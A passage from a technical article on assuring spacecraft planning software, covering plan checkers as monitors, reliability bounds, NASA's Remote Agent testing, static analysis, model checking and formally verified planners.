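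A plan checker can veto a plan, but unlike Sizewell's secondary system, it cannot do the primary system's job, which here is planning. Littlewood and Rushby call this arrangement a monitored architecture and derive a bound of the same form for it, using failures per hour instead of failures per demand. When the monitor blocks a wrong action, the system loses a function, so something else has to take over. On a spacecraft, that could be a fallback state.

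### Where the numbers come from

Testing can estimate p_A down to about 1 in 10,000 if the test cases occur in the same proportions as in real operation and the test oracle is reliable. The first condition is hard to meet for a planner on another planet, because engineers don't know in advance how often each starting state will arise.

Assessors judge the value of p_B from proofs, analysis and testing. Littlewood and Rushby consider values between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience of estimating such a probability. A single failure in a final test would show that the simple system is imperfect, and in their view developers would then have to replace it entirely. *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd)* (Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, 2017) extends the work to a second system that is only "quasi-perfect".

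Assessors will also be unsure of both numbers. Littlewood and Povyakalo found a way to combine these doubts, which Littlewood and Rushby summarise as multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. Suppose assessors are 95% confident that the planner fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 requests, and 90% confident that the checker's chance of being imperfect is below 1 in 100. Their doubts of 5% and 10% add up to 15%, so they can be at least 85% confident that the pair releases an unsafe plan on fewer than 1 in 100,000 requests.

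### When both programs share a mistake

The bound does not hold if the planner and checker rely on the same wrong specification. A "perfect" checker enforces the safety properties the spacecraft needs. A proof that it enforces the written properties is not enough if those are wrong.

Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by adding a term C, the probability of a fault common to both systems. They assume that such a fault always makes both fail:

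P(both fail) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B

They suggest 1 in 100,000 as a cautious value for C in a well-designed system. With the earlier numbers, the bound doubles to about 2 in 100,000.

Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the requirements shared by both programs omit a thruster's temperature limit. The bound rises to about 1.01 in 1,000, and 99% of that comes from the omission. Making the checker a hundred times less likely to be imperfect would only reduce the bound to about 1.0001 in 1,000, so engineers would do better to spend their time on the requirements.

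An incident on an Airbus A340 shows how a shared mistake can defeat a separate monitor. In February 2005, two engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The aircraft had two computers for moving fuel between tanks, and the system gave control to the one it judged healthier. That computer was calculating the right commands, but a fault kept it from sending them.

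A third device measured the fuel separately and could warn of low levels. But the warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed, and they had not failed by the warning computer's definition. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby trace the problem to a flawed idea of what made a fuel computer "healthy" that had entered the requirements for several components.

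They conclude that a monitor should check properties taken from the safety case, the structured argument that the whole system is safe, instead of the detailed requirements for the component it monitors. On the A340, a monitor that checked how fuel was distributed among the tanks would have revealed the problem much earlier. For a plan checker, this favours rules such as "never point the camera at the Sun" over a copy of the planner's constraints.

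Monitors can also cause harm by raising false alarms. In 1997, an Airbus A300 on American Airlines Flight 903 stalled repeatedly and rolled very fast. A monitor was programmed to treat roll rates above 40 degrees per second as implausible and as evidence of a faulty data link, so it triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor test for a faulty link. A false alarm from a plan checker matters less if the spacecraft can safely wait for another plan.

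### What the rules require

Aviation rules apply similar reasoning to software tools. DO-178C, the main guidance for software on airliners, requires developers to qualify a tool if it eliminates, reduces or automates a required process and nobody verifies its output. Qualifying a tool means producing evidence that it is dependable. A companion document, DO-330, sets out the evidence needed for each of five qualification levels.

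A code generator can insert an error into flight software, so it needs the strictest level of qualification if developers use its output unverified in the most critical software. If they fully verify the generated code by other means, they don't have to qualify the generator. A tool that only looks for errors can miss an error but not insert one, and generally needs a lower level of qualification.

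NASA's rule is broader. Under its software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, project managers must validate and accredit the tools they need to develop or maintain software. A plan checker that engineers use as a test oracle seems to fall under that rule. An onboard checker is part of the flight software, so it has to meet flight software requirements instead.

Aircraft guidelines on monitored architectures are a closer precedent for software that runs in flight. They grade software by how serious its failure would be, with Level A the most demanding. Littlewood and Rushby report that developers can meet the requirements for a Level A system by combining a complex main system built to Level C with a simple monitor built to Level A.

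### What engineers still have to trust

One reply to all this is that plan checking only moves the trust elsewhere, because the checker, its specification and the hardware all still have to be correct. That is true, and a proof shortens the list less than one might expect. Wang and Abdulaziz give an unusually complete inventory for their proved system. It includes:

- the parser
- the program that fills in the variables in the planning problem, which they have not yet proved
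- Isabelle's core
- the tool that turns Isabelle definitions into code
- the compiler, its supporting software and the hardware

Leroy gives a similar list for CompCert and worries least about the proof assistant. The hardest part to be sure of is the formal definition of what programs mean, because no proof can show that it matches what people intended. Since the definition is small compared with the compiler, Leroy suggests that experts review it, test an executable version and prove that it agrees with definitions written independently. A checker's specification could go through the same process. Chien is less optimistic about space software, where such specifications take a great deal of effort to write and need their own verification and validation.

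Much of what must still be trusted is the same for both strategies, because a verified planner and a plan checker each need a correct processor, compiler and set of requirements. Whether it is worth trusting a checker instead of a planner depends on how much simpler the checker is.

Engineers can also use the planner to test the checker. Tech Briefs describes a plan checker that Benjamin Smith and Martin Feather wrote at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory for the HSTS planning software. HSTS plans repeat some information, and the checker automatically compares the copies. A mismatch may reveal a mistake in either the planner or the checker.

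## What did NASA learn from testing the Remote Agent planner?

NASA engineers learned from the Remote Agent Experiment on the Deep Space 1 probe that an automatic plan checker makes it practical to test a planner on hundreds of cases, but does not help them decide which cases to test. NASA activated the planner in flight on 17 May 1999, according to Jónsson, Morris and colleagues in *Planning in Interplanetary Space*. One aim of the experiment was to find a way to test such software. Smith, Millar and colleagues, in *Validation and verification of the remote agent for spacecraft autonomy*, wanted a credible test strategy that would also "scale up" to missions with more autonomy.

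Remote Agent combined a planner, an executive and a diagnosis program that used commands and sensor readings to work out which components had failed. A small mission manager chose the goals for each period. During the experiment, the software ran the probe's ion engine, photographed asteroids for navigation and dealt with simulated faults.

### How the planner built a plan

Like MrSPOCK, the planner laid out each plan on timelines, including ones for the spacecraft's pointing direction, camera and power supply. It began from an incomplete plan containing only the starting state and the goals, then added whatever the domain model required.

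For example, *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Bernard, Gamble and colleagues, describes the model's entry for thrusting. The engine needed 2,416 watts while thrusting and had to be in standby immediately before and afterwards. The spacecraft had to hold a constant direction throughout. If it was pointing elsewhere, the planner had to add a turn, and it got the length of the turn from the attitude control software.

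Most additions to the plan involved a choice, and the planner used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to decide which option to try first. When it reached a dead end, it undid its most recent choice and tried the next option, a method called chronological backtracking. If the mistake lay many choices back, the planner could spend a very long time working through later options before reaching it, which the engineers called "thrashing".

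The plans were small by the standards of a modern computer. Each had 90 to 134 constraints and 15 to 25 activities for the executive to carry out. The planner took 50 to 90 minutes to produce each plan, using about a quarter of the flight processor's capacity.

### Choosing a few hundred tests

Smith and colleagues reduced the planner's inputs to 20 parameters, such as the health of the camera, the direction the spacecraft was pointing and the plan's start time. Many of these could take a huge number of values, so a test engineer picked a few that seemed likely to matter, or a high, a middle and a low one. The length of a turn, for instance, got six values between 30 seconds and 20 minutes. Even so, there were about 30 billion combinations, although operating rules excluded some of them.

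The engineers selected cases from these combinations in two ways. For the "all-values" tests, they started from a baseline input that they knew would produce a valid plan and changed one parameter at a time. If parameter i has vᵢ values, the number of cases is:

1 + Σ(vᵢ − 1)

For three parameters with two, three and six values, varying one parameter at a time takes 1 + 1 + 2 + 5 = 9 cases, compared with 36 for every combination. When a case failed, the engineers knew that the changed parameter was responsible.

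The "all-pairs" tests covered every pair of values for every two parameters. In the same example, 18 cases are enough. One case covers many pairs at once, so the number of cases grows only with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and a few hundred cases can cover a system with 80 parameters or more. However, each case differs from the baseline in several ways, which makes a failure hard to explain. When an all-pairs case failed, the engineers looked for an all-values case that had failed with one of the same values, and provisionally attributed both failures to the same defect. They investigated further only if the all-pairs case still failed after the repair.

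The tests included 119 all-values cases, 126 all-pairs cases, and 22 more that the engineers added to exercise the planner's interfaces with other software. Smith and colleagues also report 289 cases for a test cycle, while Bernard and colleagues report about 269.

The test cases stayed close to what the engineers expected to fly. They were variations on two mission profiles (lists of goals), one lasting 12 hours and the other six days. The tests therefore gave good evidence of how the planner handled goals similar to those profiles, but very little of how it would handle others.

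### Two specifications for one checker

The engineers used two oracles. One only checked convergence, meaning whether a plan had arrived within the time limit. For correctness, they used Smith and Feather's plan checker. According to *Automatic Generation of Test Oracles*, the checker loads a plan into a database and runs each condition as a query, which takes about two minutes for a typical plan.

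Some of the conditions came from the domain model. Its constraints said that if the plan contains an activity A, it must also contain an activity B that stands in a certain time relation to A. One of them concerned idle periods in the engine's thrust schedule. An idle segment had to run directly into a thrust segment, with no gap between them. Feather and Smith's translator turned this into a query equivalent to:

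∀x [Idle(x) → ∃y (Thrust(y) ∧ Meets(x, y))]

This means that a thrust segment must begin exactly when each idle segment ends. If an idle segment ends at 14:00 and the next thrust segment begins at 14:05, the plan fails the check. A separate query tested whether a thrust segment also came directly before the idle one, so the engineers could see which half of the constraint a plan had broken.

The model contained more than 200 constraints like this. Feather and Smith had translated a few by hand in a pilot study, but translating them all that way would have been tedious, and the modellers kept changing the model. With an automatic translator, the engineers could produce new checks each time.

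These checks tested whether the planning engine enforced its own model. If a plan broke a translated constraint, the engine had failed to do so. But if the modellers had forgotten the rule about gaps, the translator would have produced no check for it, and a plan with a five-minute gap would have passed. This is why Smith and colleagues saw little point in validating the model against itself.

To test the model, the checker also compared every plan with the small, separate set of requirements, which were written in the same kind of logic and which spacecraft engineers had reviewed in English. The requirements were only partly independent of the model because the planning team wrote both, so a misunderstanding within the team could have affected each of them. The engineers' review was the main protection against this. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that the requirements could be incomplete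 and that the English could differ from the logic.

Smith also used the checker to test whether the modellers had expressed certain rules correctly. The planner's language was so restrictive that the modellers sometimes had to break an obvious rule into several constraints. The database language was more flexible, so Smith could write the original rule as a single query and check whether the plans obeyed it. A plan that broke the original rule would reveal a mistake in the constraints, even if it satisfied all of them.

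The checker needed testing too. Feather, who was not a planning expert, began with a plan that an expert had approved. If the checker reported faults in it, the checker was probably wrong. Feather found missed errors harder to notice, and so planted errors in good plans to see whether the checker caught them. Feather also compared the constraints that the checker had applied with the planner's record of which constraints had led to each activity.

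A plan without any thrusting satisfies every constraint about thrusting but gives no evidence that the planner handles thrusting correctly, so the checker reported such cases separately from ordinary passes. It also listed conditions that the current plan left for the next one to satisfy.

### What the engineers found

Smith and colleagues counted 193 defects. They found 129 with the all-values and all-pairs tests and 64 by other means, including the interface tests and chance discoveries during development.

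| Type of defect | All-values tests | Added by all-pairs tests | Other means | Share found by the two test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan in time | 20 | 12 | 1 | 97% |
| Incorrect plan | 37 | 5 | 9 | 82% |
| Interface | 25 | 3 | 24 | 54% |
| Engine | 22 | 5 | 30 | 47% |
| All | 104 | 25 | 64 | 67% |

The two test sets caught 88% of the known defects involving missing or incorrect plans, but only half of the interface and engine defects. The gap is unsurprising, because the engineers had chosen the parameters to vary goals and spacecraft states, which mainly exercises the domain model.

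A single unusual value was enough to trigger most of the defects that the test sets caught. Testing pairs of values mattered more for defects that stopped the planner from producing a plan, and accounted for 12 of those 32. Smith and colleagues suggest that such failures often arise when several constraints interact, so changing a single value is less likely to trigger them.

The 88% figure is probably too high. *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* (Nayak, Bernard and colleagues, 1999) lists 211 problem reports for the planner during 1998 and another 22 change requests in early 1999. The later problems were found outside the formal tests, and in the vast majority of them the planner ran out of time. The table has only one defect of that type under "other means", so it seems to omit these problems. If 20 of them were separate defects, the test sets caught about 71% of the defects,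 not 88%. This estimate is rough because several requests may have had the same cause.

### Why the late failures escaped the tests

One reason was a wrong assumption about the inputs. The engineers had tested turns of up to 20 minutes, but real turns could take more than an hour.

A late change of goals also caused problems for the planner. In March 1999, two months before the experiment, the Deep Space 1 project ruled that Remote Agent must not switch off the camera, because of temperature concerns, and must limit thrusting to about 12 hours. The team replaced the six-day profile with a two-day one. The longer profile had spare time between activities, so the planner could usually fit everything in on the first attempt. The shorter profile removed that slack, so the planner had to backtrack and sometimes thrashed.

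The third reason was the way the engineers had chosen their cases. One defect depended on three quantities at once: the time needed to start the ion engine, the time until the next navigation window, and the length of the turn from the thrusting direction to the first asteroid. All-pairs tests can miss a defect like this. Suppose that each quantity has two values and the planner fails only when start-up is slow, the window is soon and the turn is long. These four tests cover every pair of values:

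| Test | Engine start-up | Navigation window | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fast | Late | Short |
| 2 | Fast | Soon | Long |
| 3 | Slow | Late | Long |
| 4 | Slow | Soon | Short |

None of the test cases combines all three troublesome values, so the planner passes every test. The engineers found the real defect by luck while integrating the software. With an equation relating the three quantities, they would have known which values to test, but their method of generating cases did not account for the domain model's structure.

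Testing every triple would cover this example, but Smith and colleagues expected diminishing returns, because the all-pairs tests had found only about 20% more defects than the all-values tests. They suggested testing small combinations everywhere and adding a few larger ones chosen by analyzing the model.

With little time left, the engineers tried a version of that idea. They focused on when the spacecraft might need a new plan after a fault. The two-day profile had 172,800 possible times, one for each second. Using their knowledge of the model, they identified 25 moments when the plan's structure would change, and wrote 88 test cases at, near or between them. They found two more bugs and worked out that the planner would fail to find a plan at about 0.5% of start times, or roughly 14 minutes in two days. They flew the planner with that weakness and prepared a procedure in case it failed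 to find a plan.

### Six weeks of work for each round

The pace of testing depended on engineers' time, not computer time. A full round of tests took 5.6 work-weeks. Engineers spent 3.0 of these updating and debugging the test cases and tools, 1.5 reviewing the results, and 1.0 filing and closing bug reports. Running the cases and the oracles took them only 0.1. At the overall rate, they could handle about ten cases per working day.

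The updates took so long because other engineers were still changing the software. A new kind of goal in the model, for instance, could invalidate the files that described the test inputs. The corrections usually took a day or two, but the testers then had to find changes that nobody had documented. If they missed one, a case could fail or pass for the wrong reason, and they had to run it again.

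Diagnosing failures also took a lot of time. In a typical round, the engineers spent eight to ten working days on cases in which the planner had produced no plan, but only two or three on incorrect plans. The checker identified the activities in an incorrect plan that broke a requirement, but when there was no plan, the engineers had only a record of the search. They checked it for excessive backtracking or compared it with the record of a similar case that had succeeded. Smith and colleagues mention an earlier method of Chien's that would have helped, in which the planner ignores the troublesome constraints and produces a flawed plan for people to inspect.

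The time needed for testing eventually made it hard to fix known bugs. From January 1999, a board of senior team members had to approve every change to Remote Agent. It rejected 18 of 66 requests overall and six of the last ten. According to Nayak and colleagues, each fix changed software that had already been through several rounds of testing, and there was no longer time to repeat them all. The board often preferred to leave a bug in place and restrict the flight scenario so that the bug would not matter. An independent checker on board would have reduced the need to repeat the correctness tests.

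### No way to measure coverage

Smith and colleagues could not say how much of the planner's behaviour their tests had covered. Testers of ordinary software can count the lines or branches of code that their tests have run. This count is less useful for a planner, because a few plans may run most of the engine's code while exercising only a small part of the domain model. The team knew of no coverage measure for planning models and had no time to develop one.

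The simplest of several proposed measures would count how many of the model's constraints the tests had exercised, and in how many different ways. Feather and Smith's checker already reported which constraints each plan had exercised, so some of this information was available. Another measure would cover goals that compete with each other. If goals A and B both need power, the tests should include cases with too many As, cases with too many Bs, and cases where a mix of the two needs too much power. This would focus testing on the interactions that had caused the late failures.

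Smith and colleagues also estimated how many cases they would need to test a much wider range of goals, with up to three goals of each type. With about 140 parameters, all-pairs testing would need 175 cases if each parameter had three values and 337 if each had five. At ten cases a day, the larger set would take one person about seven weeks, not much longer than an existing round. All-values testing would need between 884 and 1,700 cases. Testers would also have to filter out impossible sets of goals automatically to avoid wasting time on failures that the planner did not cause. Nobody knew whether all-pairs testing would find most of the defects.

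The onboard planner showed no faults during the experiment, but it produced only a handful of plans. Smith and colleagues concluded that they still had no objective measure of its reliability.

### Was there a plan check on board?

NASA used the plan checker to gain confidence in the planner before flight, but the planner flew without the checker, and each plan went directly to the executive. The protections around Remote Agent that Bernard and colleagues describe in detail do not include an independent plan checker.

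Before the flight, engineers used an automated tool to check the expected scenarios against the flight rules, and specialists in each part of the spacecraft reviewed records of simulated runs. They also ran a copy of the planner on the ground to predict what the onboard one would do. These checks gave evidence about expected plans but could not cover a new plan that the spacecraft might need after an unexpected fault.

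During the flight, the protections monitored the spacecraft instead of the plan, so they could respond only after a bad plan had begun to cause trouble. The diagnosis program compared sensor readings with the values expected after each command. If Remote Agent failed to resolve a fault quickly enough, the probe's ordinary fault protection would shut it down and take over. Controllers on Earth could also shut down Remote Agent with a single command. Nayak and colleagues say that this tight control was important in persuading the project to accept the experiment.

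Neither Bernard and colleagues nor Nayak and colleagues explain why Remote Agent had no onboard plan checker. Practical reasons probably played a part. Remote Agent had 32 megabytes of memory and used up to 29 in tests, which left little room for another program. Feather and Smith had built their checker on a research database for use in testing, so the team would have had to prepare and test it for flight. The experiment was also short, and the team watched it around the clock. McHale reports that Remote Agent ran for 29 hours from 17 May, until a timing fault in the executive interrupted it, and for six more hours on 21 May. A plan checker would not have prevented that interruption.

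But it could have been useful at the beginning. As the planner worked on its first plan in flight, engineers saw from its telemetry that it was backtracking much more than it had in a ground test the day before, under what they believed were the same conditions. The plan turned out to be correct. The engineers later discovered that the spacecraft's file of asteroid targets differed from the one on the ground, so the planner had been solving a problem they had not tested.

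Bernard and colleagues regard this as a success for the planner. They argue that the team had tested how the planner handled each individual picture, and that confidence in individual behaviours can add up to confidence in a new combination. Several of the late failures are a reason to be cautious about that argument, because they came from combinations of conditions that were harmless separately. An onboard checker could have tested that first plan against the written requirements before the executive started it, even though nobody on the ground knew that the targets had changed.

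## Can a planner itself be verified?

Researchers have proved that some planners produce only valid plans, but those planners solve simpler problems than a spacecraft's planner has to. The proofs do not cover planners that handle durations, battery charge and pointing directions together, so engineers have to combine weaker methods that each examine a different part of such a planner.

Menzies and Pecheur (2004), in *Verification and Validation and Artificial Intelligence*, rank the methods from weakest to strongest: testing, monitoring the running program, static analysis, model checking and theorem proving. Stronger methods generally require more expertise, one of the reasons Chien gives for their limited use at NASA.

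### What a run of passed tests can show

A planner that passes every test may still fail in flight, and a short calculation shows how often. Suppose engineers draw 289 test cases at random from the situations the planner will meet in flight. (A Remote Agent test cycle had 289 cases, though the engineers chose them deliberately.) If the planner fails in a fraction p of situations, it passes all 289 independent tests with probability (1 − p)²⁸⁹. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still consistent with the result at 95% confidence:

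p = 1 − 0.05^(1/289) ≈ 0.0103

A run of 289 passes supports the claim that the planner fails on less than about 1% of requests, which still allows for about 100 failures in 10,000. As a rule of thumb, ruling out a failure rate of p takes about 3/p passes in a row, or 3,000 for a rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3 million for 1 in a million. If a test fails and engineers repair the planner, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, should start counting again.

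In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center argued that testing cannot establish the very low failure rates expected of life-critical software. Aviation's usual target for catastrophic failures is one in a billion flight hours. To support that figure with 95% confidence, engineers would need to test for about 3 billion hours without a failure, which is roughly 340,000 years on one computer or 340 years on a thousand. A robotic spacecraft can accept a much higher failure rate, so random testing is more useful for its planner than for an airliner's controls.

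Even the 1% figure holds only if the tests are drawn at random, in the proportions in which situations will occur in flight. Engineers may find more defects per test by choosing values likely to cause trouble, but they then can't estimate a failure rate from the number of passes. Suppose a planner fails only when three conditions coincide, as in the Remote Agent defect that engineers found by luck. If each condition holds independently in 30% of real situations, the planner fails in 0.3³, or 2.7%, of them. It will still pass a deliberately chosen set of any size that never combines all three conditions. With 289 random cases, the chance of missing the combination is 0.973²⁸⁹, or about 0.04%.

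Software that passes a test may still fail in the same situation later because, as Pecheur points out, the concurrent parts of a program can interact in a different order on each run. After a year of testing, Remote Agent's executive deadlocked in flight because two of its threads, or parallel strands of execution, interacted in an order that had never come up in a test.

Run-time monitoring gets more information out of each run. A monitor checks the program's events against stated properties, so nobody has to read the logs. Menzies and Pecheur describe its use on the 35,000-line controller of K9, an experimental rover. Each test case was a plan, from which the software derived the properties the run should have. The monitor revealed a potential deadlock and an error in how the controller interpreted plans. But like testing, monitoring only covers the runs that take place.

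### Static analysis

A static analyser checks source code, without running it, for errors such as reading past the end of an array, following an invalid pointer or using a variable that has no value yet. Some analysers also find concurrency errors, such as two threads changing the same data without protection. In *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration*, Brat and Jonsson distinguish fast tools that may miss errors from tools that are guaranteed to cover all the code.

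PolySpace Verifier, a tool with full coverage, marks each piece of code with one of four colours. Green code is free of the errors the tool looks for, red code is certain to fail, orange code might fail, and grey code can never run. According to Menzies and Pecheur, such a tool tends to produce a very large number of orange warnings, most of them false alarms, which makes the real errors hard to find.

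Static analysis is the only formal method that NASA's autonomy projects use routinely. Chien reports its use on Earth Observing One, on the image-targeting software of three Mars rover missions and on Perseverance's planner.

A clean result from static analysis doesn't show that the plans are safe. A planner whose model lacks a Sun-angle rule can schedule a turn toward the Sun without making a memory error. Static analysis is still useful to engineers who rely on a plan checker, because a memory error in the planner could keep the check from working.

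Planners are also harder to analyse than most flight software. Brat and Jonsson explain that flight programs traditionally reserve all their memory at start-up and mostly use fixed arrays, which keeps memory use within known limits. A planner builds lists and trees that grow as it runs, and analysers have generally handled these poorly. Brat and Jonsson saw promise in new techniques that could track the order of items in certain kinds of list.

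### Model checking the domain model

A model checker can explore every state that a domain model allows, and so prove that no permitted sequence of activities breaks a given rule, whereas a plan checker covers only one plan. In an experiment that Pecheur describes, NASA researchers translated a small planning model of a robot for three model checkers and found several flaws that testing had missed. The fastest checker, SMV, took 0.05 seconds, while the others took about 30 seconds. But the researchers left out the model's timing information, so the checkers could not have caught a pure timing error, such as a transmission that starts three minutes before the camera has finished. Model checking a domain model also does not check the planning engine, which may fail to enforce a correct model or fail to find a plan, and it cannot show that the model matches the real spacecraft.

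Preparing a program for analysis can take longer than the analysis itself. In 1997, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center used the model checker Spin on parts of Remote Agent's executive and found five concurrency bugs. The checking took less than a week, but turning the program into a model small enough for Spin took about a month and a half of work. The deadlock that later occurred in flight was in a different part of the executive but was the same kind of error as one of the five.

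Domain models need less preparation because they are already abstract descriptions. Pecheur describes an automatic translator for the models that Remote Agent's diagnosis program used. Menzies and Pecheur report that SMV could check one such model in less than a minute, although it had about 10⁵⁰ states. The model described a plant that would make rocket propellant on Mars, and it suited SMV unusually well because every state could be reached in at most three steps.

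Pecheur recommended verifying the engine and the model separately. The engine's designers would prove its algorithms correct once, using a theorem prover, and the developers of each application would run a model checker on their own model. Pecheur thought developers would only do this if it were as easy as pressing a button next to the debugger. Model checking could not handle a complete planner, so Pecheur proposed analytic testing as a compromise. The real engine runs in a simulated environment, and a test driver stops it at choice points, such as whether a component fails, and systematically tries the alternatives. To keep the number of runs manageable, engineers would limit the testing to a few typical mission scenarios.

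Brat and Jonsson called verifying a planner an "enormous challenge" because planners search spaces too large for any tool to examine in full. They recommended combining static analysis and model checking with automatic code generation, which lets engineers choose program structures that the tools handle well. They also wanted to verify each component separately, under stated assumptions about the others. For example, an executive might be safe as long as no plan runs the camera and transmitter together. Engineers would then have to show that the planner never produces a plan that does. An onboard plan checker could enforce the same assumption on each plan.

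Menzies and Pecheur also recommend plan checking as an alternative that takes less effort. They describe the database checker that Feather and Smith built for Remote Agent as much simpler than model checking but still very informative. In their view, the approach would suit any system whose constraints and outputs are statements of fact rather than procedures.

### A planner with a proof

In *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020) proved the central parts of a planner correct in Isabelle/HOL. The planner turns a planning problem into a logical formula and gives it to a SAT solver, a general-purpose program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a formula. Each formula can be satisfied only if a plan exists within a fixed number of steps, h. If there isn't one, the planner can try a larger h.

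Suppose a camera starts cold, heating makes it warm, and it has to be warm to take an image. If each action takes one step, the formula includes these rules for every step t:

- imageₜ → warmₜ (taking an image requires a warm camera)
- heatₜ → warmₜ₊₁ (heating makes the camera warm)
- imageₜ → takenₜ₊₁ (taking an image produces one)
- (¬takenₜ ∧ takenₜ₊₁) → imageₜ (an image can appear only if the camera took one)

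The formula also requires that the camera is cold and there is no image at step 0, and that there is an image at step h. With h = 1, it has no solution, because the camera would have to take the image while cold. With h = 2, the solver can set heat₀ and image₁ to true, and a decoder turns this solution into the plan "heat, then take the image".

Abdulaziz and Kurz proved that their encoding is sound, so any plan the decoder returns is valid. They also proved that it is complete, meaning that if a valid plan exists within h steps, the formula has a solution.

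The decoder returns a plan only if the solver's answer satisfies the formula, so engineers don't have to trust the solver when it reports a solution. Even this verified planner is therefore sound partly because it checks the output of an unverified program. If the solver reports that no solution exists, engineers need either a verified solver or a certificate they can check.

The verified encoder was about ten times slower than the one in Madagascar, an established SAT-based planner with no correctness proof. It also often ran out of memory, because it built the whole formula before writing any of it out. Abdulaziz and Kurz ran both encoders on competition problems, with one of Madagascar's optimisations switched off, and passed the formulas to the Kissat solver. Among formulas that had a solution, Kissat solved 6,103 from Madagascar and 4,015 from the verified encoder. One domain accounts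 for more than half of each total, and without it the figures are 2,975 and 1,118. When the verified encoder finished, however, Kissat solved its formulas much faster than Madagascar's.

The comparison also exposed bugs in Madagascar. In at least 24 cases, Madagascar produced a formula with no solution although a short enough plan existed. A plan checker could not have caught this error, but the completeness proof rules it out in the verified encoding.

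The planner handles only classical problems. It can plan to heat a camera and then take an image, but it cannot represent a 20-minute transmission or a 30 Wh battery limit. It also rejects actions with conditional effects, which depend on the state in which the action takes place. It relies on unverified software to translate PDDL problems into its input format and fill in their variables.

The program that computes the encoding has about 1,200 lines, and the proof has about 17,500. Wang and Abdulaziz put the verified checker for classical plans at about 3,000 lines, including definitions and proofs. By this rough measure, the planner took about six times as much formal work as the checker.

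A SAT-based planner is also one of the easier kinds to verify. The solver uses most of the computing time, so the encoder doesn't need many of the optimisations that would complicate a proof. Wang and Abdulaziz consider it "most likely infeasible" to verify an entire solver that matches the best unverified ones, because those use so many optimisations.

### Proofs written by AI

For classical planning, that judgement already looks too pessimistic. *LeanPlan* (Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that has machine-checked proofs and solves more problems than a leading unverified planner. The verified planner searches for the shortest plan with A*, a standard algorithm that uses a heuristic to estimate how many actions remain. If a plan exists, A* is certain to find a shortest one as long as the heuristic never overestimates.

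An AI agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol writes a heuristic for each domain and proves two properties of it in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant:

h(s) = 0 for every goal state s

h(s) ≤ c(a) + h(s′) whenever action a leads from state s to state s′

Here h(s) is the estimate and c(a) is the cost of the action, which is always 1 in LeanPlan. Each action can lower the estimate by at most 1, and the estimate must be zero at the goal, so it can't start higher than the number of actions in any plan that reaches the goal.

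In one domain, a lift carries passengers between floors. The heuristic is 2W + R + F, where W is the number of passengers waiting, R is the number on board, and F is the number of other floors the lift still has to visit. W is doubled because a waiting passenger has to both board and leave. With three passengers waiting, one on board and four other floors to visit, every plan needs at least 6 + 1 + 4 = 11 more actions.

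A separate program rebuilds the agent's work and rejects proofs that add assumptions or skip steps, and Lean's small core checks the rest, so users don't have to trust the agent. The agent succeeded in all 13 domains. Of the problems in the ten domains taken from the 2023 planning competition, LeanPlan solved 281 and Scorpion, the unverified planner, solved 221. Scorpion's task is harder because it works on any domain without preparation, whereas LeanPlan needs a new heuristic for each one. Needing a new heuristic would be a small disadvantage for a spacecraft with one domain model.

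Other researchers are extending formal proofs to more parts of planning. *A∗ with hmax Definitely Finds Optimal Plans* (Behnke, Kilian and Gattinger, 2026) applies formal verification to a planner that uses A* with a general-purpose heuristic. *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning* (Traytel, 2026) proves the soundness of certificates that show no better plan exists. According to the notes to the proof files, *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, AI models wrote the early part with a person steering them, and Claude Fable 5 wrote the rest "without requiring much interaction".

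These projects are good evidence that verifying a planner now takes less human proof-writing. They are weaker evidence about total human effort, because we know which lines AI wrote but not how many hours people spent on definitions, supervision and review. LeanPlan also covers only actions of equal cost and no duration, so it is still far from a verified planner for a rover.

AI help makes plan checkers, as well as planners, easier to verify. Traytel's proofs concern a planner's output, and so does the system that Wang and Abdulaziz extended largely with AI. A checker may therefore still take less work to verify than a planner. But if both become easy enough to verify, engineers may decide that a planner proof is worth having for assurances a checker cannot provide, such as that the planner will find a plan when one exists.

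### Which obstacles would a plan checker share?

Chien names specification, representation, tractability and expertise as obstacles to using formal methods in space autonomy. Chien still thinks formal methods may offer the best chance of reliable autonomy, because testing and human review scale badly as systems become more complex. Each new test parameter with five possible values multiplies the number of combinations by five, and all-pairs tests cover only some of them. A proof can cover every combination, although finding one may also become harder as the system grows.

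**Specification.** To prove that a planner is sound, engineers need formal descriptions of the domain model, the planning algorithm and the condition that every plan must meet. Chien objects that the descriptions of the algorithm and the condition are laborious to write and may be wrong. A plan checker removes the need to describe the algorithm, but most of the difficulty remains. Engineers still have to define what a plan means, write the requirements formally and find out whether those requirements are right, and this last step may be the hardest.

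Space applications combine pointing geometry, continuous quantities such as battery charge, and several time scales, and Chien sees each of these as a considerable challenge for formal methods. A proof about the planner has to cover every possible angle and charge level, whereas a plan checker can calculate the values for one plan. To check a turn, it can use trigonometry to calculate the angle to the Sun along the way and compare it with the 45-degree limit. It still needs an accurate description of the turn, and it may miss the smallest angle if it samples too few moments. Engineers face the full difficulty again if they want to prove the checker correct. Abdulaziz and Koller's proved checker, for example, cannot represent a battery's charge.

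**Tractability.** Proving a property often means searching every possible execution, and a model with only 100 true-or-false facts has about 10³⁰ states. Model checkers can sometimes handle enormous state spaces, as SMV did with the propellant plant, but engineers can't rely on that for every model. Wang and Abdulaziz note that planning becomes undecidable when numeric quantities have no upper or lower limits, meaning that no program can always determine whether a plan exists. A plan checker mostly avoids both problems because it only replays a given plan, except when plans have flexible times or the checker has to reconstruct a task hierarchy.

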